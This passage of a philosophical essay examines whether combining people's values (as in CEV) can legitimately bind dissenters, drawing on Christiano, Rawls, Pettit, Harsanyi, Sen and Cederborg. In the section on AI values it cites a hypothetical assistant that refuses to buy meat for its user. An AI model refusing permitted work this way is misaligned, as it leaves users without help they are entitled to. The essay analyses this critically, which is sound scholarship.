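Thomas Christiano defends the authority of democracies in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that people disagree about what justice requires, make mistakes, and tend to favour ideas that suit their own lives. A society can still treat them as equals, in a way they can all see, by giving each an equal say in its decisions. A citizen who ignores a law because he voted against it puts his own judgement above that of his fellow citizens, and so wrongs them even if the law is a bad one.

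This gives losers a reason to comply that does not depend on how good the result is, but it has limits. A majority cannot use its votes to take away a minority's vote or basic liberties, because that would deny the equality that gives the vote its authority. Christiano also thinks a democracy has less authority over a group that loses every time.

Equal weight in a calculation is different from an equal say. CEV would count everyone's extrapolated wishes, but nobody would have the chance to argue, persuade others or change sides after listening to them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes the same distinction with an election. Even if a machine could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. Someone who values elections only for choosing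 good leaders could accept the prediction instead. On Christiano's view, the prediction would give the losing side no reason to comply.

### Terms that each person has reason to accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls proposed that citizens use political power properly only under a constitution whose essentials everyone, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. These essentials cover basic rights and the structure of government, and people may still disagree about ordinary laws. A Catholic and an atheist can both endorse freedom of worship, each for reasons the other rejects.

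Rawls requires endorsement only from reasonable citizens, who are willing to offer others fair terms and accept that honest people will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live. A state may therefore act against a violent sect without the sect's agreement. In the Babyeaters' case, the result depends on whether they count as reasonable. If they do, nobody may impose a ban that they could not be expected to endorse. If they don't, their objection does not block the ban, but the Superhappies would still need to show that they deserve to judge who is reasonable.

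Gerald Gaus set a stricter standard in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). A rule has authority over a person only if she has sufficient reason, by her own values, to accept it. Gaus tests this by comparing the rule with having no shared rule on the matter. The rule fails if any member of the public would be better off, by her own values, without one. This gives everyone a veto, but a weak one. Almost everybody does better under some system of property than under none, so many different systems pass, and a society can settle on one of them through habit and history.

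The result of Gaus's test therefore depends on the baseline. Babyeater adults would rather have no rule than a ban on eating children, so the ban fails. A rule allowing them to eat children also fails if the children count as members of the public. Neither side then has authority over the other, and anyone who uses force to protect the children has to justify it without claiming that the adults are bound to accept it.

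### Shared control

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit considers three grounds on which a state might be legitimate: it provides benefits, its officials are knowledgeable and virtuous, or it does not subject its citizens to an independent will. Pettit, who belongs to the republican tradition that goes back to the defenders of the Roman Republic, rejects the first two because they would make a benevolent despot legitimate. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on the master staying kind. The subjects of a benevolent despot are unfree for the same reason, even if he never interferes with them.

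The Superhappies fit this description closely, since the weaker species depend on their goodwill. Pettit's alternative requires citizens to share equally in controlling what the state does, but it does not require each citizen to consent or the people to command the state directly. His test for those who lose a decision, developed in *On the People's Terms* (2012), is whether they can regard the unwelcome result as bad luck rather than the work of someone else's will.

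Pettit also has an unusual view of what citizens owe a legitimate state. He thinks the duty to obey a law comes mainly from the law's fairness, since foreigners who live in a country have this duty too. Legitimacy adds a duty to oppose laws only from within the system, without trying to overthrow it. In return, the state must provide ways to oppose its laws. Civil disobedience is one of these, because protesters who break a law in public and accept the punishment do not deny the state's power to punish them.

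Simmons reached the most sceptical conclusion. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he examined the arguments from consent, fair play, gratitude and natural duty, and found that none of them applied to most citizens of existing states. An immigrant who swears an oath of citizenship may have consented, but few people do anything similar. He later argued that a state may be justified because it is better than any alternative, and still have no right to the obedience of someone who never agreed to it.

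If Simmons is right, people who want to impose a compromise cannot appeal to the authority of ordinary states, because most states have none. They also cannot argue that someone must obey a system just because it would be good for him. Some uses of force could still be justified, since anyone may stop a murderer without having authority over him, and Simmons thinks that people should refrain from murder and theft whatever the law says.

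### How large a majority?

Many voting rules lie between unanimity and dictatorship. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared them in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by imagining a person who chooses a rule before she knows which proposals will come up. Other people may pass measures that harm her, but this becomes less likely as the required majority grows, and under unanimity she can veto anything. The time and effort needed to reach agreement also grow with the required majority, and they grow fastest near unanimity, where each remaining opponent can demand large concessions for his vote. The best rule minimizes the total burden of the expected harm and the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

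The trade-off that Buchanan and Tullock drew as general curves is easier to see with made-up numbers. Let *q* be the share of voters who must agree. Suppose that others' decisions have an expected cost to a voter of 120(1 − *q*)², and that reaching agreement costs her 40*q*².

| Required share | Cost of others' decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.5 | 2.5 | 70 |
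| 50% | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A three-quarters majority is best here. If we write *a* for 120 and *b* for 40, the total is lowest where −2*a*(1 − *q*) + 2*bq* = 0, so *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the decisions could do three times as much harm, *a* would be 360 and the best majority would rise to 90 per cent. Simple majority rule therefore has no special status in this model. A group might let half its members choose the colour of a bridge but require nearly all to agree before it takes someone's property.

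The model's zero in the table covers only harm from measures that the group passes. It leaves out harm that continues because someone vetoed a remedy, which is a serious omission when values conflict. The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that a chooser would prefer simple majority rule if she is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, and minds losing a measure she wants as much as suffering one she does not want. Under unanimity, one Babyeater could keep the eating of children legal for ever. The children would suffer the harm without having a vote.

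Buchanan and Tullock also wanted everyone to agree on the voting rule itself, before people know enough about their future interests to rig it. Hardly anyone has taken part in such an agreement. For everyone else it is a hypothetical contract, with the weaknesses Ronald Dworkin found in such contracts.

### A decision that nobody can reopen

The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Opponents of the ban could campaign against it, ignore it or move abroad. A procedure that combined everyone's values once, and gave the result to a machine or a civilisation too strong to resist, would leave the losers none of these options. The justifications for binding dissenters were mostly written for states like the American one, and some depend on features this procedure would lack.

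Locke's theory is one of them. He thought people could remove a government that betrayed their trust, by force if necessary, and that those who had consented only tacitly could end their obligation by leaving. Pettit's theory has a similar problem. Even if everyone had equal influence over the original decision, nobody would control what happened afterwards, and a duty to oppose decisions only within the system makes little sense if the system allows no opposition.

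Making the decision permanent weakens Christiano's argument but does not defeat it. A single vote in which everyone took part would treat them as equals when it was held. But people learn and change their minds, and the losers would become a permanent minority, over which Christiano thinks a democracy has less authority. People born later would have had no say. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, permanence makes a bad decision more harmful, because a person who loses can neither repeal it nor make up for it by winning next time. The required majority should then be close to unanimity. But delay also does harm, so this does not show that everyone should wait until the last opponent gives in.

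Raz's account applies best to such a procedure, because it doesn't require that people be able to repeal anything. If a procedure helped people follow their reasons better than they could unaided, it could have authority for as long as it did so. But it would be hard to know when it had stopped helping. People usually discover that an authority is unreliable by disobeying it, comparing it with rivals or looking at its mistakes, and a procedure that nobody could oppose might prevent all three. Raz also limits authority to questions where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself, which would exclude much of what a compromise between ways of life has to settle.

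States do make some decisions that are meant to last. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish human dignity as a basic principle or end democracy. Rawls could accept this easily, since he wanted the essentials of a constitution to be stable. But such rules mostly protect people's ability to go on arguing about everything else, so they offer little support for settling those other questions permanently.

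A defender of finality can reply that some questions should stay closed. If the Babyeaters could reopen the matter every ten years, children might die after each vote, and a law against murder is no less legitimate for never being up for repeal. This is right about murder, because murder is wrong and its victims have a claim to protection. Those reasons would apply even if no procedure had combined anyone's values, so they support a permanent ban on killing but not the permanent changes to pain, humour and romance that came in the same bargain.

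### Choosing values for artificial intelligence

Companies that build AI systems face a practical version of this problem, because they have to decide how those systems should behave towards people who disagree. In an early statement of the problem, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2020 that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree with it, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on them. He therefore looked for a fair way to choose principles. They might be principles that different traditions already support, such as human rights, that people would choose in Rawls's original position, or that people had voted for.

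Gabriel thought that voting could add something to a good justification, because endorsing a principle binds people to it in a way that merely having good reason to accept it does not. He suggested that weak AI systems may not need this endorsement, but systems making decisions for whole countries may.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what the vote is supposed to make permissible. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user stops her from using it for that purpose, but does not order her to become a vegetarian. So they think the main worry is coercion by whoever chose the assistant's values, more than a false claim to authority. Whether she is coerced depends on her alternatives. If she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, she is no worse off than a customer whose local supermarket sells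 only vegan food. Keeping several differently designed systems available could therefore prevent the coercion without a vote. This would not work for CEV as Yudkowsky described it, since a single machine would act for everyone.

Steingrüber and Baum also doubt that a vote could do all its supporters hope. Any democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that some of those affected may reasonably reject. Voting on those assumptions would require another procedure with assumptions of its own. And if the builders include only what everyone accepts, the result may give a machine too little guidance, while adding anything more would again coerce those who disagree. Steingrüber and Baum present these as problems to solve and favour combining expert judgement with public participation. States face the same regress. Democracies have never solved it by proof, but they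 lessen the problem by letting people amend the procedure later.

A popular vote can also produce bad rules. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that the legitimacy of a process for making norms is distinct from the quality of the norms. They note that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and that 67 countries still criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex. They want developers to train AI to be competent within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let it adapt to local values only if it still meets that standard. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, similarly argues that a system trained to please a group of human raters has conformed to a procedure, which does not make it just.

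The distinction also counts against Kazeev and Phan. If a legitimate process can produce bad norms, then someone with no right to decide for others can produce good ones. Kazeev and Phan answer that the floor's standards don't depend on anyone's preferences, because accuracy is judged against reality and competence by results. This helps to show that developers could measure whether a system meets the floor, but not who may decide that these standards outrank a community's values. They themselves want developers to publish the floor and their reasons for it, and to let affected communities challenge it, which is hard to explain if only the quality of the norms matters.

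In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" in the sociologist's sense: a power is legitimate when those subject to it widely believe it to be rightful. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, much as social media companies did when they gave people new ways to speak and then had to explain why they should set the rules. He wants recognised public institutions to make the rules, in terms that people can follow, with an impartial review for anyone who objects. Widespread belief does not make a power morally permissible, since propaganda can produce that belief. But the review Abiri wants is also a form of control, and Pettit's theory would require something like it even if nobody complained.

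Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, applies this to the AI company Anthropic, which in January 2026 published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants its model Claude to have. Abiri admires the document but argues that explaining a decision to people does not make a company answerable to them. He also worries that such a thorough text makes open questions look settled. He contrasts it with a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. Their principles overlapped with the company's by roughly half. A model trained on them showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's principles, and performed as well on language and reasoning tasks.

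The experiment supports Abiri's claim that public participation is feasible and makes a difference, but it is weaker evidence about legitimacy. Lower bias shows only that the principles were better in one respect, and 1,000 Americans cannot authorise rules for users in dozens of other countries.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also distinguishes a fair procedure from a fair structure. If an AI that screens job applicants recommended people from every group at the same rate, its outcomes would be fair in one sense. Its procedure would still be unfair if applicants could not correct its errors, and its structure would be unfair if its makers had excluded disabled people from its development. Structural fairness is a particular concern for CEV because its programmers would define what counts as a volition.

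Existing law is one alternative to private rule-making. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends using legal rules to guide AI systems, on the grounds that democracies make their laws through public and accountable institutions, whereas the public has little part in most current training methods. Rules taken from the law have whatever legitimacy the law has. This works within a democracy, but no legislature represents all of humanity, and the laws of an unjust state would not provide the same legitimacy.

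A different proposal in *Living constitutions* (2026) is for a country to draft, test, criticise and revise the principles of its own AI models in repeated rounds, with the public taking part. This comes closer to the conditions that make losing a vote tolerable, because those who lose one round can try again in the next. It also requires the models to remain open to change, so that a new draft still affects what they do.

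## Can any way of combining values be fair to someone who rejects it?

Suppose nine people must choose one of three plans. Four of them rank the plans A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. If each person votes for a favourite, A wins with four votes. If the group compares the plans two at a time, B wins, because five people prefer it to A and seven prefer it to C. Both methods count everyone equally, but whoever chooses the method determines which plan wins. If the group compares the plans in pairs without asking the four supporters of A about the method, it imposes both plan B and the rule that selected it on them.

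People often raise this objection to CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine act on what humanity would want if it were better informed. On Arbital, the objector complains that whoever decides how to combine people's wishes is deciding the outcome himself, and that talk of a higher justice is sophistry. The page answers that someone who has to choose can still choose more or less considerately. A man who loves volcano lairs and has the machine build one for everybody is being inconsiderate to the people who don't want one, even though he isn't being selfish.

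That is a good answer to someone who thinks all methods are equally self-serving, but it does not single out one method as fair. In a comment beneath the page, the reader who disputes equal weights lists alternatives that would each seem fair to somebody, such as counting everyone who has ever lived, or every creature whose wishes a machine could extrapolate.

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that there is no correct method for combining people's values. If a machine models one woman's wishes badly, she can object that it got them wrong, because she had wishes before the machine modelled her. But humanity has no wishes of its own until somebody supplies a rule for settling disagreements, including disagreements about how to settle them. Each rule creates a different "group" that wants different things. A person can therefore object that a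 rule is bad for her, but not that it misrepresents what humanity wants.

This goes slightly too far, because people do agree about some things. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, a rule that picked the other would misrepresent them all. Respecting unanimous preferences therefore rules out some methods, and a theorem in economics shows how much it leaves undecided.

### Harsanyi's theorem

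The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that two modest-looking demands lead to the weighted sum. His theorem concerns prospects, which may be certain outcomes or lotteries, such as a 30 per cent chance of peace and a 70 per cent chance of war. It assumes that each person ranks prospects according to the axioms of expected utility. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects and contain no cycles, small enough changes in probability must not reverse a strict preference, and mixing the same third prospect into two others must not change which of the two is preferred. Anyone who ranks prospects this way acts as if she gave each outcome a utility and maximised the probability-weighted average.

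Harsanyi then required two things of the group:

1. The group's own ranking must obey the same axioms.
2. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. If some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too.

It follows that the group's utility function *W* has the form

*W*(*p*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*p*) + *c*,

where *u*ᵢ(*p*) is person *i*'s expected utility from prospect *p*, every weight *w* is positive, and *c* is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

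The proof starts with two prospects where each person gets the same utility from both. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. *W* can therefore depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two prospects, each person's utility is the average of what the two would give her, and by the first requirement *W* is also the average of its two values. A function that always turns averages into averages has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

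Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate their own favourite plan at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.6. If Ann's weight is *w* and Ben's is 1 − *w*, the three plans score *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.6. The compromise wins when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If *w* is 0.7, or even 0.999, Ann's favourite wins and Harsanyi's conditions are still met, so Ben cannot use the theorem to object.

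It also takes the group's membership as given. Arbital would leave other mammals out of the extrapolation, partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. A vegan who wants the machine to protect animals would have to use some of her own influence for that, while her neighbours used theirs for themselves.

Someone who rejects the outcome can also reject Harsanyi's axioms. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that they give no weight to fair chances. If two patients need the only dose of a drug and would benefit equally, the equally weighted sum of their expected utilities is the same whether a doctor gives it to one of them outright or tosses a coin. Most people would think the coin fairer, and the patient who goes without might accept the result of a toss but resent the doctor's choice. Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that losing after a fair chance is a better outcome than losing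 without one, so the utilities should already reflect the difference.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject more of the framework. They argue that rational agents need not obey the axioms, that a single number cannot represent values that people refuse to trade off, and that adding up preferences is the wrong goal for AI. They would rather have many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A dissenter might find this easier to live with, since losing the argument about one system would not settle the norms for the others. But someone would still have to decide who counts as affected and what happens if the negotiations fail.

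### Giving everyone an equal say

Utility has no natural unit, so an obvious reply to Ben, that the weights should be equal, means nothing until somebody puts everyone's utilities on a common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord) compares several ways of doing this.

One familiar solution scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other scales are just as symmetrical, such as scoring the worst option 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1. The 0-to-1 scale also gives great influence to anyone who sorts all options into two classes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show this with moral theories in place of people. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying.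 A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. On the 0-to-1 scale, the lie is as bad under the theory that forbids lying as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so she must tell the truth.

They prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a set of utilities spreads around its average. They argue that this comes closest to giving every theory, or every person, an equal say. Cederborg tests the idea on a man called Bob, who values one option and thinks all the others equally worthless.

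This Bob's power grows with the number of options. Suppose there are *N* options, and he rates his favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. His average is 1/*N* and his variance is (1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*), which is close to 1/*N*. Raising the variance to 1 means multiplying his utilities by about √*N*. For an ordinary person whose utilities are spread evenly, the same procedure leaves a gap of √12, or about 3.5, between the worst and best options. With a million options, Bob's favourite leads the others by 1,000, enough to outvote 288 ordinary people who rank it last. To outvote eight billion, he needs about 8 × 10²⁰ options.

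A machine that could reorganise the world would have many more than that. Cederborg points out that it could choose its own successor, and describes a family of designs in which each person's representative has anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Even with only two people, this family contains about 10⁴⁰ designs. Bob would therefore get exactly the successor he wanted, whatever he wanted it for.

Few people resemble Bob. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also wrote mainly about one person weighing several theories, and Cederborg agrees that the problem does not arise there. The case still matters because it does not depend on a mistake, since the procedure has perfect information about Bob's wishes and applies an intelligible standard of equality. The 0-to-1 scale would reduce his influence to that of one person among billions, but it would restore the advantage of people who think in absolutes.

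### A united majority

A vote avoids these comparisons by ignoring how strongly people feel. In the example of the nine people, B beats each of the other plans in a two-way contest. The Condorcet criterion requires a voting rule to choose such an option whenever there is one.

Cederborg imagines a machine that obeys this criterion for all of humanity. A bloc of 51 per cent agrees about everything, and its members would mildly prefer, other things being equal, that the machine hurt the remaining 49 per cent as much as possible. That option beats every alternative by 51 per cent to 49, so the machine must carry it out. In a group of a hundred people, it would have to do so even if each member of the majority gained 0.1 and each victim lost 100, for a total gain of 5.1 and a total loss of 4,900.

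Real democracies use majority rule without such results. Cederborg attributes this to the limited powers of elected officials and to the risk of civil war if a majority persecuted nearly half the population. People who barely care about the persecution will not take that risk. A machine that no one could resist would remove the risk, and with it the reason for restraint. Majority rule may therefore seem fair partly because minorities can fight back.

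One could forbid the majority to violate basic rights, as constitutions do. The minority's protection would then come from the list of rights, not the vote, and someone would have to write that list before the voting began.

### Bargaining with people who want to hurt others

Another way to restrain a majority is to make it uncertain of winning. Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 that a person unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament, with delegates for each theory in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates negotiate as though a random draw from the votes would decide the outcome, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Yudkowsky adapted the idea to CEV by giving each person a delegate. In Cederborg's example, the 51 per cent would back down at once, because they would have to bargain as though they had a 49 per cent chance of losing everything.

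The imagined draw gives the negotiations a baseline, which theorists call a random dictator. If the delegates reach no agreement, each expects one voter, picked at random, to decide for everyone. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) showed that this baseline rewards people who want to harm others. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and added figures to it in a note on Arbital the same year.

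Let 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim, and let the other 99 per cent want an outcome worth +1 to an ordinary person. At the baseline, an ordinary person expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

An outcome worth 0 is better than this, so her delegate should accept it. The 1 per cent can demand all the world's resources for their own purposes, leaving everyone else with nothing of value, and the delegates of the 99 per cent will count it as a gain.

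The size of the concession depends on how much harm the 1 per cent would like to do:

| Value to each victim of what the 1% want | Ordinary person's baseline |
|---|---|
| −50 | 0.49 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −200 | −1.01 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 |

In the last row, ordinary people would agree to a guaranteed outcome worth −9 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of −1,000. In general, if a share *p* of the population would inflict a harm of size *h*, the baseline is (1 − *p*) − *ph*, which is negative whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *h*). If the harm is a million times as bad as the good outcome is good, about one person in a million is enough to make the baseline negative. Cederborg describes fanatics who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture. Their delegates would settle for a lesser punishment, which could be arbitrarily terrible as long as the machine can model something much worse.

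The fanatics are sincere, so understanding them better does not weaken their position. A blackmailer, by contrast, does not really want to carry out his threat, and a machine that could read his mind might ignore it. The problem can also arise without a superintelligence. One reader of Cederborg's 2023 post suggested a smaller version in which five people, one of them a sadist, bargain over cake and spanking.

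Every delegate in the parliament agrees to the final bargain and does better than at the baseline, so by the usual definition it is a Pareto improvement with unanimous hypothetical consent. But the heretics agree only because the procedure began by giving the fanatics a chance of ruling them, which the fanatics were never entitled to. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from a random-dictator baseline, and that people who cannot reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, are not fit to implement CEV.

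### Forbidding whatever makes anyone worse off

If the threat of torture is the problem, the parliament could consider only Pareto improvements on the world as it is, which would rule out torturing the heretics. Cederborg replies that this would rule out every other action too, because among billions of people, anything a powerful machine did would make things worse for somebody. He says the same is true of inaction.

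His claim about actions is convincing if a person's losses include the frustration of her wishes about other people. Someone who thinks heretics deserve to suffer loses when the machine cures a heretic's cancer, and one such person is enough to block the cure. His claim about inaction depends on the baseline. If the comparison is with a world where nobody built the machine, a machine that does nothing leaves everyone as they were and so harms nobody. The rule would then be coherent, but it would require the machine to do nothing while people died of curable diseases.

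Either way, a person who rejects every change gets what she wants, and everyone a change would help misses out. To avoid this, a procedure has to count some losses and disregard others.

### A veto over preferences about oneself

Cederborg proposed that the machine ignore any preference about a person unless the preference is a form of concern for that person's well-being, or that person would approve of counting it. It would discard the fanatics' wish to torture heretics before the bargaining began, so their delegates could not use it as a threat.

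Giving people real influence over which preferences about them a machine adopts changes what kind of procedure it is, as Cederborg shows with the example of Dave, who cracks his knuckles. Dave likes being someone who enjoys it. Everybody else wants him to stop enjoying it, they all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any views about autonomy. A machine that does what the group wants will alter Dave's mind, whereas one that gives him this influence will leave him alone. No machine can do both, so Cederborg concludes that "do what humanity wants" is an unsafe instruction for any individual, whatever formula defines what humanity wants.

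He is right that protecting Dave means overruling the group in this case. But the case excludes concern for autonomy by stipulation, whereas most real people would object to altering someone's mind over a habit like that. A group that cared about autonomy might choose to protect Dave, but his safety would then depend on other people continuing to care. Pettit's republicans would regard that dependence as a kind of subjection, even if nobody ever interfered with him.

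The exception for concern about well-being creates a larger difficulty, because the Superhappies' wish to alter the Babyeaters would count: they sincerely believe that an end to pain would be good for the Babyeaters. Fanatics who think that torture purifies a heretic's soul could also claim the exception, though Cederborg would presumably deny that this is concern for well-being in any ordinary sense. Without the exception, a preference about Steve would count only if he approved of it, which is closer to Enoch's idea of having the final say.

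It is also unclear which preferences are about Steve. If his neighbours want to demolish the temple where he worships, their preference is about a building. Cederborg himself observes that a clever machine could hurt Steve through whatever he cares about. Many preferences also concern several people. A Babyeater child's veto would cancel its parents' wish to eat it, but the parents might claim a veto over the wish to stop them, since that wish is about them. The rule needs a further principle to decide between the two claims, and the natural one, that nobody has a right to kill, does not come from combining anyone's preferences.

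### The builders' check

The protection in CEV is for the people who build the machine. Arbital asks what they should do if 90 per cent of humanity, however much they learned, would still want a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. This majority might enjoy its power so much that even a strongly opposed minority could not outbid it in the parliament, and the builders would then have helped to create something they thought monstrous.

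Under the proposed check, the machine first extrapolates what everyone would want. It then separately extrapolates what the project's contributors would want, giving more weight to those who contributed more. This second extrapolation can only accept or reject the first. If it rejects the result, the machine starts again from all of humanity but leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors reject this version too, the machine shuts down. They are supposed to judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow, not whether rejecting it might get them something they prefer.

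The judges are extrapolated versions of the contributors because actual people might reject moral progress. The page suggests that if the ancient Greeks had looked at their extrapolated future, they might have been appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle. The page also considers letting one living person inspect the result and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room rigged to explode if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out.

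The page defends giving a veto only to the contributors on the ground that people need not let their own power be used against them. Although such a veto looks like special pleading, the defence is persuasive for the final stage. An engineer who discovers that she is building a torture chamber may stop work even if most of the town wants one, and stopping imposes nothing on the town. Her neighbours have no such veto because they are not doing the work. People could still die if the contributors shut down a machine that would have saved them, but a duty to save them would not extend to running a machine that enslaves others.

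The defence is weaker for the middle stage, where the contributors keep the machine running after it has left out some people's wishes. Those people still have to live under the result. Arbital calls this poetic justice, since anyone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others do so. That argument may show that a would-be tyrant is inconsistent, but it does not show that the contributors are entitled to rule him. They would also be excluding his wishes because of what he would do with power he has never had.

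The check is also unequal, because a result that appalled a tenth of humanity but not the contributors would go ahead. If the check exists because nobody should have to live under something monstrous, that tenth has as good a claim to a veto as the contributors. But if everyone had a veto, a single fanatic could stop the machine because it treated heretics too kindly. So the contributors may refuse to run the machine, but this gives them no special right to decide what it does to everyone else.

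### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

Personal vetoes and unanimous preferences can conflict even when nobody wants to torture anyone. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that society should leave some private matters to the individual, such as the colour of his walls or whether he sleeps on his back or his belly, even if a majority would like to decide them. He required only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of alternatives. He then proved that no procedure can guarantee this while also handling every possible set of preferences and always respecting unanimity.

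His example involves one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, notorious at the time for its sex scenes. Either the prude reads it (*a*), the lewd man reads it (*b*), or nobody does (*c*). The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would prefer that the prude had to.

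| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | *c*: nobody reads it | *a*: the prude reads it | *b*: the lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | *a*: the prude reads it | *b*: the lewd man reads it | *c*: nobody reads it |

If the choice is between the prude reading the book (*a*) and nobody reading it (*c*), only the prude's reading is at stake, so his preference should decide, and *c* ranks above *a*. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it (*b*) and nobody reading it, the lewd man's preference should decide, and *b* ranks above *c*. But both men prefer *a* to *b*, so unanimity puts *a* above *b*. The group then ranks *c* above *a*, *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, so whichever outcome it picks, it ranks another one higher.

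The same thing can happen when the two private choices have no outcome in common. Let one person have the final say between *x* and *y*, and another between *z* and *w*. Suppose the first ranks the outcomes *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Their private choices put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. Both people prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, and these shared preferences complete the cycle.

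A weighted sum gives each outcome a number, so it never produces a cycle. It also respects unanimity, so by Sen's theorem it must sometimes override a person's private choice. If each man's first choice gets 2 points, his second 1 and his last 0, then with equal weights *a* scores 3, *c* 2 and *b* 1. The procedure therefore chooses *a*, and the prude has to read a book that he could have left closed. A machine carrying out this result would have to force him to read it, or change him so that he wanted to.

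Some critics accept the proof but reject Sen's idea of liberty. In his reply to the economists Hillinger and Lapham, Sen noted that they did not dispute the theorem's validity, and admitted that he had feared arguments about definitions. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post about an objection by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, is much harsher, complaining that Sen seems to treat liberalism as an attempt to turn people into model followers of John Stuart Mill. A liberal society lets people have interfering wishes and stops them only from using force to act on those wishes.

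This suggests that the two men could make a deal. The prude would agree to read the book if the lewd man left it alone, and each would be giving up a right voluntarily. In 1974, Allan Gibbard developed a theory of rights that people can waive in this way. If both men actually consent, the result needs no other defence. But the deal is hard to keep, because once the prude has the book, he would prefer to close it and the lewd man would prefer to borrow it. Sen objected that enforcing such a contract would mean policing what people read in private. A procedure that imposes the deal without asking the men, on the grounds that they would have agreed to it, takes away their right to decline.

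Nozick replied that rights should remove certain options from collective choice before society ranks the rest, rather than enter the ranking themselves. Each man decides about his own reading, so the prude does not read the book, the lewd man does, and the result is *b*, though both would have preferred *a*. Nozick accepts that loss for the sake of liberty. A related reply is that people could agree unanimously on a code of rights and then accept whatever happens under it, even if they would all have preferred something else in a particular case.

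Others would discount meddling preferences, which are preferences about what other people do within their own sphere. The agreement on *a* over *b* depends on such preferences, since the prude wants to control what the lewd man reads and the lewd man wants to embarrass the prude. Without those preferences, unanimity no longer favours *a* and the cycle disappears. This resembles Cederborg's rule, but his exception for well-being could bring the cycle back. The prude thinks the book would harm the lewd man, and if the lewd man also believed that it would do the prude good, both could claim to be acting out of concern for the other.

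Defining freedom differently does not necessarily avoid the problem. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that Pettit's idea of freedom has nearly the same formal structure as Sen's, and so leads to a version of the same conflict. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung later proved a similar result for people who understand the same events in different ways, a difference that some had hoped would soften the paradox.

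Sen's example shows that even a demand for unanimity can take away a person's control over his own reading. Unanimity had seemed like the one demand no dissenter could object to, since it applies only when no one dissents. Nozick's reply seems the most promising for someone who fears an imposed compromise, because it protects her before anyone starts combining values. But it works only if people agree on what each person may decide alone. The prude and the lewd man could probably agree that a man's reading is his own business. Babyeater parents, however, would claim their children's lives as theirs to decide, and anyone who disagrees would have to impose a different rule on them.

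## Do the gains from ending a conflict justify imposing the terms?

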